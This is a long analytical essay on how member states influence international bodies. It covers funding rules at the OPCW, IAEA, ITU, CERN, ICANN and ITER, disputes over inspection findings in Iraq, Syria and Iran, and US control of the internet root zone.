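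A member may pay late without meaning it as a threat. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, a briefing for the US Congress, attributes some late American payments to budget calendars, since the OPCW's financial year starts in January and the American one in October. A president also doesn't fully control the money. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* reports that the first Trump administration proposed large cuts to UN funding and withheld some contributions, but Congress gave most UN bodies more than the administration had requested. To tell pressure from ordinary lateness, we need to know whether the government asked for something in return, as Washington did when it wanted Bustani removed.

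### Gifts, chosen shares and fees

According to the Congressional Research Service's *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions*, the IAEA has a regular budget and a technical cooperation fund, which had a target of $89.6 million in 2021, and also accepts extra gifts from donors. These gifts can give a donor more say than its dues do. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* reports that some governments insisted on a small regular budget and then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. The United States has long been a major donor of this kind, and China has become a significant one.

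On the IAEA's board, 12 of the 35 members can block a budget, so a minority can keep common funds scarce, and individual donors can then decide which extra work goes ahead. A donor that pays for inspections the board wants anyway gains influence at most. The donors' role comes closer to capture if the secretariat repeatedly neglects work for lack of a rich member to pay for it, even though most members want it done.

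Each government in the ITU chooses its own share by picking a number of contribution units, from a small fraction of a unit for the poorest countries to 40 or more. Companies that take part in the union's work also pay. The United States pays a much smaller share there than its 22% at the OPCW, so the union would lose less if American money stopped. But an unhappy government can choose fewer units at the next opportunity without going into debt or breaking a rule.

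Most of ICANN's income comes from companies under contract to it, which are the registries that run domain endings such as .com and the registrars that sell domain names to the public. The largest payer is Verisign, which runs .com. ICANN does not depend on dues from governments, so a government cannot cut off its funding by refusing to pay. A registry that refused would risk losing the right to run its ending. But ICANN earns more when these companies sell more names, which gives it a financial reason to favour the industry it oversees.

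The OPCW uses a charge of this sort in one area, requiring members that have declared chemical weapons or weapons factories to repay the full cost of checking them. A state under inspection could try to gain leverage by refusing to pay, but it would be defaulting on a specific debt for work inspectors had already done on its territory.

Under CERN's convention, the council sets each member's contribution according to the country's average net national income over the latest three years with available figures. The council can make allowances for special circumstances, such as a low income per person. It can also cap the percentage of a programme's cost that any one member pays. Once it has set a cap, it can change it only if no member taking part in the programme votes against the change.

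That last condition stops a majority of small countries from raising the ceiling against the wishes of the big payers. In 1954 Britain and France paid the most, just under 24% each. Germany now pays the most, about a fifth. If Germany stopped paying, CERN would lose about the same share of its dues as the OPCW would lose if the United States stopped. The ceiling limits how dependent the laboratory can become on one country, but members with large economies still pay most of the cost.

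### How ITER's members pay in parts

ITER's members went much further to keep control of their money. The European Union, as host, pays about 45% of construction costs, and the other six members pay about 9% each. According to Nuclear Engineering International, members supply nine-tenths of the total as finished components, systems or buildings. Most of each member's spending therefore goes to its own companies.

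The members also wanted to learn how to build a fusion reactor. *Nuclear physics*, a 2015 article by Bernard Bigot, who became ITER's director-general that year, explains that they divided the work so that each could gain experience, and that they share the resulting intellectual property. Under this system no member can keep the technology to itself or steer the main contracts to its own industry. A government that controlled the director-general would not gain much, because most of the money never passes through the central organisation.

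The ITER Organization, the central body in France, writes the specifications for a part, then signs an agreement with the domestic agency of the member responsible for it. Each member has its own domestic agency, a purchasing office that is legally independent of the ITER Organization. The agency invites bids, chooses a company and supervises the work. The company ships the part to France, where the ITER Organization has to make it fit with the other members' parts.

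The vacuum vessel, the doughnut-shaped steel chamber in the middle of the reactor, is the best example of what this costs. The original plan gave seven of its nine sectors to Europe and two to South Korea. India was to supply shielding for the inside of the walls, and Russia and South Korea the ports. The pieces have to fit together with millimetre precision, yet the two makers of the sectors used different techniques and tolerances, and each needed its own mock-ups and quality checks. A change to one component often required changes to others, which led to more talks between the centre, the agencies and their suppliers. According to Bigot, this had already cost tens of millions of euros by 2015.

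When something went wrong, the members argued over who should pay. The director-general could not end the argument by paying for the repair, because there was no central reserve. Bigot thought such a project needed a reserve worth about 20% of its fabrication costs and called it naive not to have set one up much earlier.

Payment in parts also makes the total cost hard to know, since each member promises a component and pays whatever it costs to make at home. The partners express their shares in a virtual currency, the ITER unit of account. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports American estimates of $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion for the United States' 9.1% share, which would put the whole project at $43 billion to $71 billion. Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed* gives an earlier estimate of €13 billion, scaled up from Europe's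 share. Some of the difference comes from allowances for delay and risk, but such a wide range gave the council little basis for controlling costs.

The arrangement kept any one member from controlling ITER, but it also gave each of the seven the power to delay the project. If a member withholds 9% of a cash budget, the body can usually cut back somewhere. If a member fails to deliver a part that nobody else makes, assembly may have to stop. Bigot compared the machine to a very complicated Lego construction, in which a single missing piece, however small, harms the whole project.

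### The 2013 assessment and the new director-general

National interests also shaped the central organisation. At first, a deputy director-general from each member ran one large department and acted as that member's official representative. Japan got the right to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the site to Europe, and the members also let it name the second, Osamu Motojima. Motojima said political pressure had sometimes prevented him from appointing the best people. Robert Iotti, the American chairman of the ITER Council, replied that Motojima had been free to appoint them but had not always been willing to resist the pressure.

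In 2013 a team led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, reviewed how ITER was working. In its summary, which leaked to the New Yorker, the team warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". It described the leadership as weak and criticised the poor relations between the centre and the domestic agencies. Its 11 recommendations included a new director-general and fewer senior managers. The team also told the council to start behaving like a board of directors.

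An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011. This time Motojima asked the council for more authority and flexibility, in slides for a Washington meeting in December 2013 (Motojima 2013). In February 2014 the council unanimously approved reforms in response to every recommendation, according to Fusion Power Associates.

The threat of losing American money may have helped to change the council's mind. That spring Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee that funded the American share, threatened to delete the $150 million requested for the next year, calling it a chance "to experience the power of the purse". The United States had a 9% share, but its threat to stop paying had more influence than a share of that size would suggest, because the other six members could not easily replace the components it supplied. This was influence rather than capture, since an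 independent team had recommended the changes and all seven members had approved them.

Bigot took over in March 2015 on condition that the director-general have authority over the whole project. The domestic agencies stayed legally independent, but their heads joined a new executive board that met at least once a month to settle disputes. Engineers from the centre and the agencies began working in joint teams. Bigot also asked the members to pay into a reserve fund that the director-general could use at once when a problem arose.

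The division of work became more flexible too. In 2016 South Korea agreed to make two of the vessel sectors originally assigned to Europe, leaving Europe with five and South Korea with four, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). But the reforms could not remove the duplication. Bigot thought it was too late and too expensive to reverse decisions such as having two makers for the vessel.

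### How much of the delay came from sharing the work

ITER was originally meant to produce plasma, the very hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2018. By mid-2014, people close to the project expected this to happen around 2023. The sharing rule and the difficulty of the machine both contributed to the delay, and it is possible to estimate roughly how much each contributed.

Some of the early delay came from the sharing rule. A large hall for making ring-shaped magnets was completed in December 2011 but stood idle because contracts for the tools were late. Work on the vessel slowed while two manufacturers and several agencies negotiated changes. IFPiLM's *Iterative processes*, a 2014 commentary, blamed ITER's troubles on leadership and project management, not on physics or large-scale engineering.

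But the early schedule would probably have failed under a single owner too, because it covered parts that nobody had finished designing. According to The Engineer's *Bringing together the elements of fusion*, much of the project was still conceptual when the members first drew up the schedule and budget.

Faults in new kinds of components caused more of the later delay. Slides by Becoulet, a senior ITER engineer, list five vessel sectors that needed repair. Engineers had repaired two, one at its European supplier and one in France, but repairs to the other three, all in France, were unfinished or had not begun. Cooling pipes on the thermal shields had corroded and needed replacing. A national project making such components for the first time could have had the same problems. But it could have ordered the repairs without first working out which government would pay, so the sharing rule probably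 made even these faults slower to fix.

The change of target from 2025 to 2035 makes the later delay look longer than it was. The 2016 plan aimed for a symbolic first plasma as quickly as possible, in 2025. The 2024 plan drops that goal and aims to start real research in 2035 on a more complete machine. It also replaces beryllium with tungsten on the inner wall and adds much more heating power.

On this evidence, divided authority and an unfinished design account for most of the delay before 2015, while faulty components and redesign account for more of it afterwards. Nobody has reliably estimated how many years each cause added. But recent progress suggests that members can contribute parts instead of money without causing constant delay. Between April 2025 and November 2026, crews installed seven of the nine modules that form the core of the machine, while the members kept the same cost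 shares and domestic agencies. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) puts the work about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, which is more generous than the earlier one.

### The 2024 plan and the shortage of cash

The rising costs have been harder to deal with. ITER was originally meant to cost €5.9 billion, but by 2016 the estimate had reached about €20 billion, according to Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*. That year a review panel found that the new 2025 schedule was feasible but that the extra €4.6 billion it required was too much to hope for, as Science's *Panel backs ITER fusion project's new schedule, but balks at cost* (2016) reported. The council told the managers to find a way to meet both the schedule and the members' budgets.

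The June 2024 plan raised costs again. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reports that the estimated cost of Europe's contribution rose from €21.6 billion to €25.8 billion in 2024 prices. The plan also moves the end of the project from 2042 to 2059. The treaty behind ITER expires in 2042, and the council can extend it by only ten years, to 2052, seven years before the project is due to end.

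ITER's council took note of the plan and let everyone use it to organise their work, but did not formally approve it. The overall budget requires unanimity, so a vote would have forced all seven governments to commit to paying more. This avoided a deadlock over the schedule but left the funding unsettled.

Members still bargain over who makes what. The new design needs 48 more gyrotrons, devices that heat the plasma with radio waves. Europe's domestic agency offered to supply up to 16 of them in return for paying less cash to the centre. The auditors say the aim was to strengthen European industry in a critical technology. Such deals may suit the project, but each one leaves the director-general with less money to spend freely.

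In 2026 ITER was ahead of schedule but short of money. In *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), a press release from 26 June, the ITER Organization praised the project's progress and did not mention a shortfall. Five days later the director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, told staff to plan for a gap of about €170 million a year, roughly 20% of the organisation's income. His message appears in *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026), a letter from Renouveau & Démocratie, a union of EU staff.

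The managers planned to cut 6–8% of posts and postpone work on about twenty systems, saving some €200 million by the end of 2028. They mostly chose work that could wait without delaying the start of research. These figures come from the union, which opposed the job cuts and so had an interest in making the process look bad, but it took them from the management's own messages.

Barabaschi wrote that the organisation would resume the postponed work quickly "once funding is restored", which suggests that money it had counted on was no longer coming. Meanwhile, the members were still delivering parts. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported that Europe finished its last sector in October. Governments probably find it easier to defend spending that goes to factories at home than cash for an office in France. If so, a body whose members contribute mainly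 parts will tend to run short of the money it needs to assemble them.

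## Inspecting members and publishing the findings

ITER's members argue mostly about money and components. At the IAEA and the OPCW, governments often care more about what the inspectors report, because a finding can lead to sanctions or help justify a war.

Getting from a first suspicion to a response takes several steps, and a member that controls one of them may not need to control the others. The table shows the steps in the two bodies.

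| Step | IAEA | OPCW | What a member could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an inspection | The agency's staff, under each state's safeguards agreement | The staff for routine visits; any member for a challenge inspection | Press the staff to look elsewhere |
| Stop it | No vote, but the inspected state can keep inspectors out | 31 of 41 council members, for a challenge inspection | Refuse entry, or delay it |
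| Supply leads | Staff, satellite images, members' intelligence | Members, witnesses, aid groups | Withhold or forge evidence |
| Analyse samples | The agency's own laboratories and national ones | National laboratories that the OPCW has approved | Lean on a laboratory at home |
| Publish | Director general reports to the board | Director-general reports to the members | Press the head to change the text |
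| Act | Board can report a state to the UN Security Council | Members can suspend a state's rights or go to the Security Council | Use a veto |

The laboratory step is probably the hardest to corrupt. The OPCW sends samples to at least two laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests to keep their status, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). It also includes control samples whose contents it already knows. A government that pressured its own laboratory would therefore risk having its results contradicted by another country's.

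The controls can still cause confusion. After the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018, Russia's foreign minister said a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, one associated with Western arsenals. The OPCW replied that it had added the chemical to a control sample.

The last step, acting on the findings, is the easiest for a great power to block. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that the IAEA cannot punish anyone and can only pass information to its members and the Security Council. Five states have vetoes on the Council, including both of the IAEA's main founding rivals.

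### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory, whether or not that member has declared it. The accused state cannot refuse and may get only 12 hours' notice.

The OPCW's Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, so the inspection goes ahead if 11 members don't vote to stop it. The accuser and the accused may not take part in the decision, so if both sit on the council, nine of the other 39 members are enough to let the inspection proceed.

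Under the council's ordinary two-thirds rule, an inspection would need 28 votes in favour, and 14 members could block it. A great power on the council might well find the 13 allies it needed. Under the actual rule, it cannot vote on its own case, so it would need 31 other members to block the inspection.

The founders' mistrust both strengthened and weakened this procedure. Once the Soviet Union had accepted inspections that a state could not refuse, the United States grew more worried about its own secrets and in 1991 proposed looser terms. Under the final text, a state can cover sensitive equipment or restrict access to some rooms, as long as it tries to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way. It can also wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the suspected site. Together with the 12 hours' notice, this could give it five days to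 clean up the site.

No member has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, probably because a request is risky for the accuser. The accuser has to name the place and explain its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence even if it has moved the evidence. It can also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own laboratories. The voting rule cannot be the reason for the lack of requests, since none has reached the council.

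Governments also have easier options. They can question the accused state through the council, and if the answers don't satisfy them within 60 days, they can ask for a special session of all the members. A state attacked on its own territory can invite the OPCW in. Britain did this after the Salisbury poisoning, and the inspectors confirmed the identity of the nerve agent without entering Russia.

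The long disuse has probably made the problem worse, because the first request would now look like an extraordinary accusation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes a related problem with biological weapons, where the United States rejected a proposed inspection system partly to protect commercial secrets. A government that fears exposing its own secrets also has reason not to request inspections of others.

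*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a legal paper, argues that the United States and its allies should have used the procedure in April 2018. Instead, they bombed three Syrian sites a week after a reported chemical attack in Douma, near Damascus. The argument is strongest for one of the three, the Barzah research centre, where OPCW inspectors had seen no banned activity in November 2017. Another visit could have tested the American claims about the site, whereas bombing it destroyed evidence. But the United States, Britain and France also wanted to punish the Syrian government, which an inspection could not have done.

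### Leads from national intelligence

Inspectors often depend on governments to tell them where to look. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme turned out to be much more advanced than either the IAEA or the United States had suspected, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The agency had been checking the sites Iraq declared and had missed the rest.

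The IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could act on information from its members. In February 1993 the board looked at American satellite photographs of two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea and backed a demand for access that North Korea refused.

Only a few governments collect intelligence good enough to guide inspectors. They can direct inspectors towards an enemy and withhold what they know about an ally, and no rule on votes or seats prevents this. A secretariat can reduce the problem by buying commercial satellite images and hiring its own analysts, but it will rarely match a great power's access to intercepted calls or defectors.

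Information can also flow from an inspection body to a member. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used a UN inspection commission in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. The commission, which was separate from the IAEA, had borrowed many of its staff from governments, but its replacement employed its inspectors directly.

### What the inspectors found in Iraq

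In November 2002 the UN Security Council sent inspectors back to Iraq after four years' absence. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections. The United States, the agency's largest contributor, said Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and two pieces of evidence mattered most to that claim.

The first was a set of high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. American officials said the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while Iraq said they were for rockets. The IAEA brought in specialists in centrifuge manufacture, collected designs and purchase records, and interviewed the people involved.

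The specialists also had to explain why Iraq had wanted such precise tubes for ordinary rockets. They found that Iraqi engineers had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. The copies worked badly, so over the years the engineers and several committees changed the specifications to improve the rockets. The agency concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

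The other evidence was a set of papers that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. On 19 December 2002 the US State Department publicly accused Iraq of concealing this. The IAEA immediately asked for the evidence, then waited 47 days for it. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* recounts that analysts inside the State Department had suspected since October that the papers were fake. On 28 January, while the IAEA was still waiting, President Bush told Congress that Iraq had sought African uranium, citing the British government.

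The United States handed over its information on 4 February and admitted that it could not confirm the reports. The agency compared the format, contents and signatures of the papers with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. By 3 March it had told American diplomats that the papers were forgeries.

Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, told the Security Council four days later that the papers were "not authentic". In the same speech, published as the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, he said that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

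Vice President Cheney said on 16 March that the agency was wrong. The next day, after a warning of military action, the agency withdrew its staff, and the invasion began on 19 March. An American-led search after the war found no evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium abroad.

The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) explains that inspectors had carried out 237 inspections at some 148 places but needed another two to three months to give credible assurance, and that some uncertainty would remain even then. ElBaradei had not declared Iraq innocent, but his estimate gave governments that wanted to continue the inspections a specific alternative to war, with an approximate timetable.

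The agency resisted Washington, its strongest member, on a question Washington cared about intensely. This fits poorly with Stone's theory, which predicts heavy informal influence when the stakes are so high. But the theory also predicts that Washington would then act without the agency's agreement, as it did, because it had a good outside option. It could go to war with allies and without the Security Council's approval.

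It is harder to say what gave the IAEA its independence here. The voting rules had little to do with it, since the board did not vote on whether the tubes were for rockets. Expertise clearly helped, and so did access. Iraq opened every site the agency asked to see, including presidential compounds, so the inspectors had their own evidence to set against the American claims. ElBaradei also had political backing from France and Russia, which had formally proposed more inspections on 24 February with Chinese support. If all five permanent members of the Security Council had wanted a different answer, the same experts might have found it much harder to hold their position.

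### Who may name the attacker in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack outside Damascus and under an agreement between the United States and Russia. Reports of further attacks soon followed. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but the mission had no power of attribution, meaning an official finding of who carried out an attack.

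In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Over the next two years the investigators blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for attacks with mustard agent. On 26 October 2017 they also blamed the government for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

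Russia was fighting on the Syrian government's side. It vetoed an extension of the investigation on 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report, saying it wanted to see the report first. It vetoed again on 16 and 17 November. The last veto blocked a 30-day extension that 12 of the Council's 15 members supported, and the investigation ended.

Some of Russia's criticisms had substance. The investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, and they took no samples at the air base from which they believed the plane had flown. These were reasons to give them better access or hold them to tougher standards. Ending the investigation did not improve the evidence, and it protected an ally from further findings.

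Britain and its partners took the question to the OPCW, where no member has a veto. At a special session on 27 June 2018, members voted by 82 to 24 to let the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71. The same rule had let the United States remove Bustani in 2002. The 82 supporters were 42% of the membership, so the motion would have failed if it had needed two-thirds of all members.

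Russia objected that identifying who had used chemical weapons was the Security Council's job, and that the OPCW could take it on only if the convention were amended. Russia could have blocked an amendment alone. Supporters replied that the convention requires the members' conference to oversee compliance, which the OPCW can hardly do if it may not say who broke the rules. The supporters' reading seems reasonable, but the founders had not spelled out the power, and members predictably disagreed about it.

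The decision was probably not capture by a bloc, because more than three-quarters of those voting supported it and identifying violators serves the ban on chemical weapons. But it shows how a coalition can move a decision away from a body where a rival has a veto. That November, Russia and China opposed the budget that included money for the new investigation team, and lost by 99 votes to 27.

The team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. A year later the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions. Although Russia had lost control over who investigated its ally, it could still veto sanctions, the strongest penalty, in the Security Council.

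### The dispute over Douma

The attack in Douma on 7 April 2018 led to the most serious challenge to the OPCW's honesty. More than 40 people died in an apartment building, and investigators found two yellow gas cylinders, one on that building's roof and the other on a bed in a different building. Syrian and Russian forces took control of the town soon afterwards. OPCW inspectors did not reach the site until 21 April.

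Their final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon, but it did not identify the attacker. But if the cylinders had come from the air, suspicion would fall on the government, because the rebels had no aircraft.

Two OPCW inspectors disagreed, and their documents began to leak that May. One of them, an engineer named Ian Henderson, had compared the damage to the cylinders with the damage to the roofs. He thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand, which would suggest rebels had staged the scene.

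The other inspector, who had helped draft the first report, complained in a June 2018 e-mail that managers had prepared a revised version that overstated the evidence for chlorine. Laboratories had found chlorine compounds, but some were present only in tiny amounts and could have come from household products such as bleach. Toxicologists consulted that month also doubted that chlorine could explain the victims' heavy foaming and apparently sudden collapse, but the final report left out their doubts.

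The dissenters' supporters also alleged that a senior OPCW manager had brought three American officials to meet the drafting team in July 2018, and that the officials had insisted the government was responsible. If this happened as described, it was improper, because one member was pressing its view on investigators while they were writing their findings.

The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, commissioned an inquiry by outside investigators, who found in February 2020 that both men had breached their duty of confidentiality. Arias said Henderson had played only a minor supporting role and had written the engineering assessment without authorisation. The other man had left the OPCW in August 2018, before most of the analysis. According to Arias, neither man had seen all the evidence behind the final report, which included work by three independent engineering experts.

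This answered part of the complaint. The two men had missed several months of work, so the final report could have reached a different conclusion for honest reasons. But the inquiry was about leaks and did not test whether the toxicologists were right or whether managers had misrepresented the early results. An open scientific review at that stage, with the dissenters taking part, would have been more convincing than a finding about staff discipline.

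The later attribution report dealt more directly with the science. In January 2023 the OPCW's investigation team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. In the team's account, the one on the roof burst and quickly filled the building below with concentrated chlorine, killing 43 people whom it identified by name, while the other released its gas slowly. The team used new witnesses and further analysis of samples and gas flow. It also considered whether the attack had been staged but found nothing concrete to support that.

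A very high concentration of chlorine would help to explain the rapid deaths, one of the dissenters' best points. The 2023 report makes their account much less likely, though it came from the organisation they had accused, and its standard of "reasonable grounds" is lower than a criminal court's. Syria's government fell in December 2024, so air force records and former officers may eventually provide better evidence.

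Some defenders of the OPCW point out that it has blamed the Islamic State group as well as the Syrian government. This is weak evidence of neutrality because no member was protecting the Islamic State. A finding that embarrassed the United States or a close ally would be much stronger evidence.

The dispute also set Russia against Western members of the Security Council, as earlier disputes had. In October 2020 Russia invited Bustani to speak there in support of the dissenters, and the Western members voted to keep him out. Whatever they thought of his evidence, refusing to hear a director-general whom Washington had driven from office made the OPCW look less independent.

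### Iran and the charge of bias

Governments have argued over the inspectors' findings on Iran while two of the IAEA's members, Israel and the United States, were bombing sites the agency inspects.

The case began when IAEA inspectors found uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. Israeli intelligence supplied at least one lead. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister told the United Nations that Iran had stored nuclear equipment at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there the following year and found uranium particles. Israel had an obvious interest in the result, but its accusation alone could not have produced the finding.

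The IAEA's board voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to cooperate with this investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC* dates the vote to 12 June 2025. Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026) reports that Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States joined in nine days later.

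Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext. They suspended cooperation with it in late June, saying it had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said on CNN that month that inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. His statement undercut the main justification for the attack, but he made it after the bombing had started.

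According to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, but not to the bombed ones. Their work stopped again in February 2026, when a new war began between Iran and its two attackers. Inspections resumed in June, but only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

The board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the motion. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), it passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions, and one member could not vote because it had not paid its dues. China, Russia and Niger voted against it.

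Before the vote, Iran's ambassador accused the agency of bias. Najafi (2026), in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, called the agency's reporting "politically influenced" and said that it blamed Iran for the results of an attack. Najafi said the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of nuclear material. Najafi also argued that war had made safe access impossible, and that international law excuses a state from duties it cannot perform.

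Parts of this argument are weak. The board made its original finding a day before the start of the attacks that Iran's foreign ministry blames for the alleged breach. The board can also report a state without proof of diversion, because the standard safeguards agreement lets it do so when the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place.

The charge of capture also fits the vote poorly, because the motion would have passed by 19 votes to three even without its four sponsors. The agency does not always do what the attackers want, either. Grossi told the board in June 2026 that an attack on any nuclear facility was "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo" and that the agency had no double standards (IAEA, 2026). But he did not name the United States or Israel in that passage, and Iran has treated such general condemnations as inadequate. The European Union backed the agency's work as independent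 and impartial in EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026), though Iran would hardly consider the EU neutral.

Iran's worry about how others might use the inspectors' information is harder to dismiss. The agency reports on Iran's nuclear material to a board on which the United States has a guaranteed seat. Dunya News' *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) quotes Iran asking the board in November 2026 whether demands to see the bombed sites served any purpose except "to gather intelligence for a renewed attack". Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran may be using this argument to hide something, but a state with nothing to hide would also have reason to make it in Iran's position.

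Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November, Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead under American threats, but promised to meet its obligations once conditions allowed. The four Western sponsors replied that Grossi had said no technical obstacle prevented access. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes the exchange.

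Inspectors should normally check uranium enriched close to weapons grade every month, but they have not verified Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% since June 2025. As a result, nobody outside Iran can confirm what has happened to it. If Iran enriched it further, it could be enough for up to ten bombs.

The IAEA does not know the exact location of one of Iran's enrichment plants, at Isfahan. According to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit on the 13th, but the bombing began that morning.

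The Security Council is unlikely to help. After the board reported Iran in 2006, the founding rivals agreed in the Council to order a halt to some of its nuclear work and later to impose sanctions. The rules are the same in 2026, but the rivals now disagree. Russia and China have rejected the legal basis of the new referral, and either can veto any action (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

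An inspectorate could protect a threatened state somewhat better if its secretariat kept exact locations and building plans to itself and gave the board only totals and conclusions. Board members would then have to trust the staff's judgement without seeing all the evidence, as they already do with some confidential safeguards information. Governments that suspect the staff of favouring a rival would find that difficult, and a government with good satellites might locate the sites anyway.

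## Limiting the mandate and the host state's control

Governments also argue about what an international body may work on and whose law it must obey. The longest such argument is over whether ICANN or the ITU should manage the internet's names and addresses. ICANN worked under a US government contract until 2016, whereas each state has one vote in the ITU. The United States and its allies wanted to leave the work with ICANN, while Russia, China and a number of Arab governments wanted states to have more control, often through the ITU. ICANN had no rival founders to write rules against capture, so if such rules matter, the United States should have found it easy to capture.

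### The root zone and who could change it

Every website name ends in a top-level domain such as .com, .org or .fr. The root zone is the master list of these domains, with the addresses of the servers that handle each one. A computer looking for a .fr website uses the list to find the .fr servers, which lead it to the site. If a domain disappears from the list, names under it gradually stop working for almost everyone. Whoever controls the list could therefore cut off a country's domain or hand it to someone else.

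For years Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, maintained the list under US government contracts. In January 1998 he asked eight of the organisations that distribute it to take their copies from his machine instead of the one run by Network Solutions, the government's contractor. They did so until the US government made him reverse the change. The organisations had followed an engineer they trusted rather than the official contractor, which suggested that the government's control of the list depended partly on their cooperation.

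That June, the Clinton administration set out its plan to privatise the work, and ICANN's organisers incorporated it in California on 30 September. From then until 2016, a change to the root zone took three steps. ICANN received and checked a request, for example from the managers of .fr. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, then authorised the change. Finally, Verisign, which bought Network Solutions in 2000, edited the list and sent it to the operators.

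The United States thus had a veto over every entry. But if it had used the veto to punish another country, foreign governments and some operators might have switched to a different list. The same name could then have led to different places in different countries, and American companies would have suffered along with everyone else.

### American pressure over .xxx

ICM Registry, an American company, wanted to run .xxx, a domain for pornography. ICANN's board voted on 1 June 2005 to go ahead with contract talks. In the United States, conservative Christian groups campaigned against the domain. On 11 August Michael Gallagher, the head of NTIA, wrote to ICANN's chief executive to urge the board to take the objections into account, according to TheDomains (2010). The board had planned to consider the contract five days later. It put off the decision, then turned ICM down in May 2006 and again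 in March 2007.

ICM obtained 88 pages of internal government documents about the affair, and the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics, summarised them. ICM's president, Stuart Lawley, said in eWEEK's *Domain Wars* that Washington had treated an independent corporation as "a client agency of the United States government". Lawley had money at stake, but a more neutral tribunal later accepted much of the complaint.

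ICM was the first company to use ICANN's independent review process. Three arbitrators, led by Stephen Schwebel, a former president of the International Court of Justice, ruled on 19 February 2010. They found, by two to one, that ICANN's board had accepted in June 2005 that ICM's application met its criteria, and that reopening the question was inconsistent with "neutral, objective and fair documented policy". The Internet Governance Project reported that the arbitrators linked the board's reversal to a "volte face" by the US government in August 2005.

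The ruling was only advisory, as ICANN pointed out at the time, but the board accepted its main findings in June 2010 after a consultation that drew more than 13,700 comments (ICANN (2010)). The board approved the contract in March 2011. The Commerce Department disagreed with the approval but authorised the new entry in the root zone the following month. The department had pressed ICANN informally in 2005, but did not use its formal veto when that pressure eventually failed.

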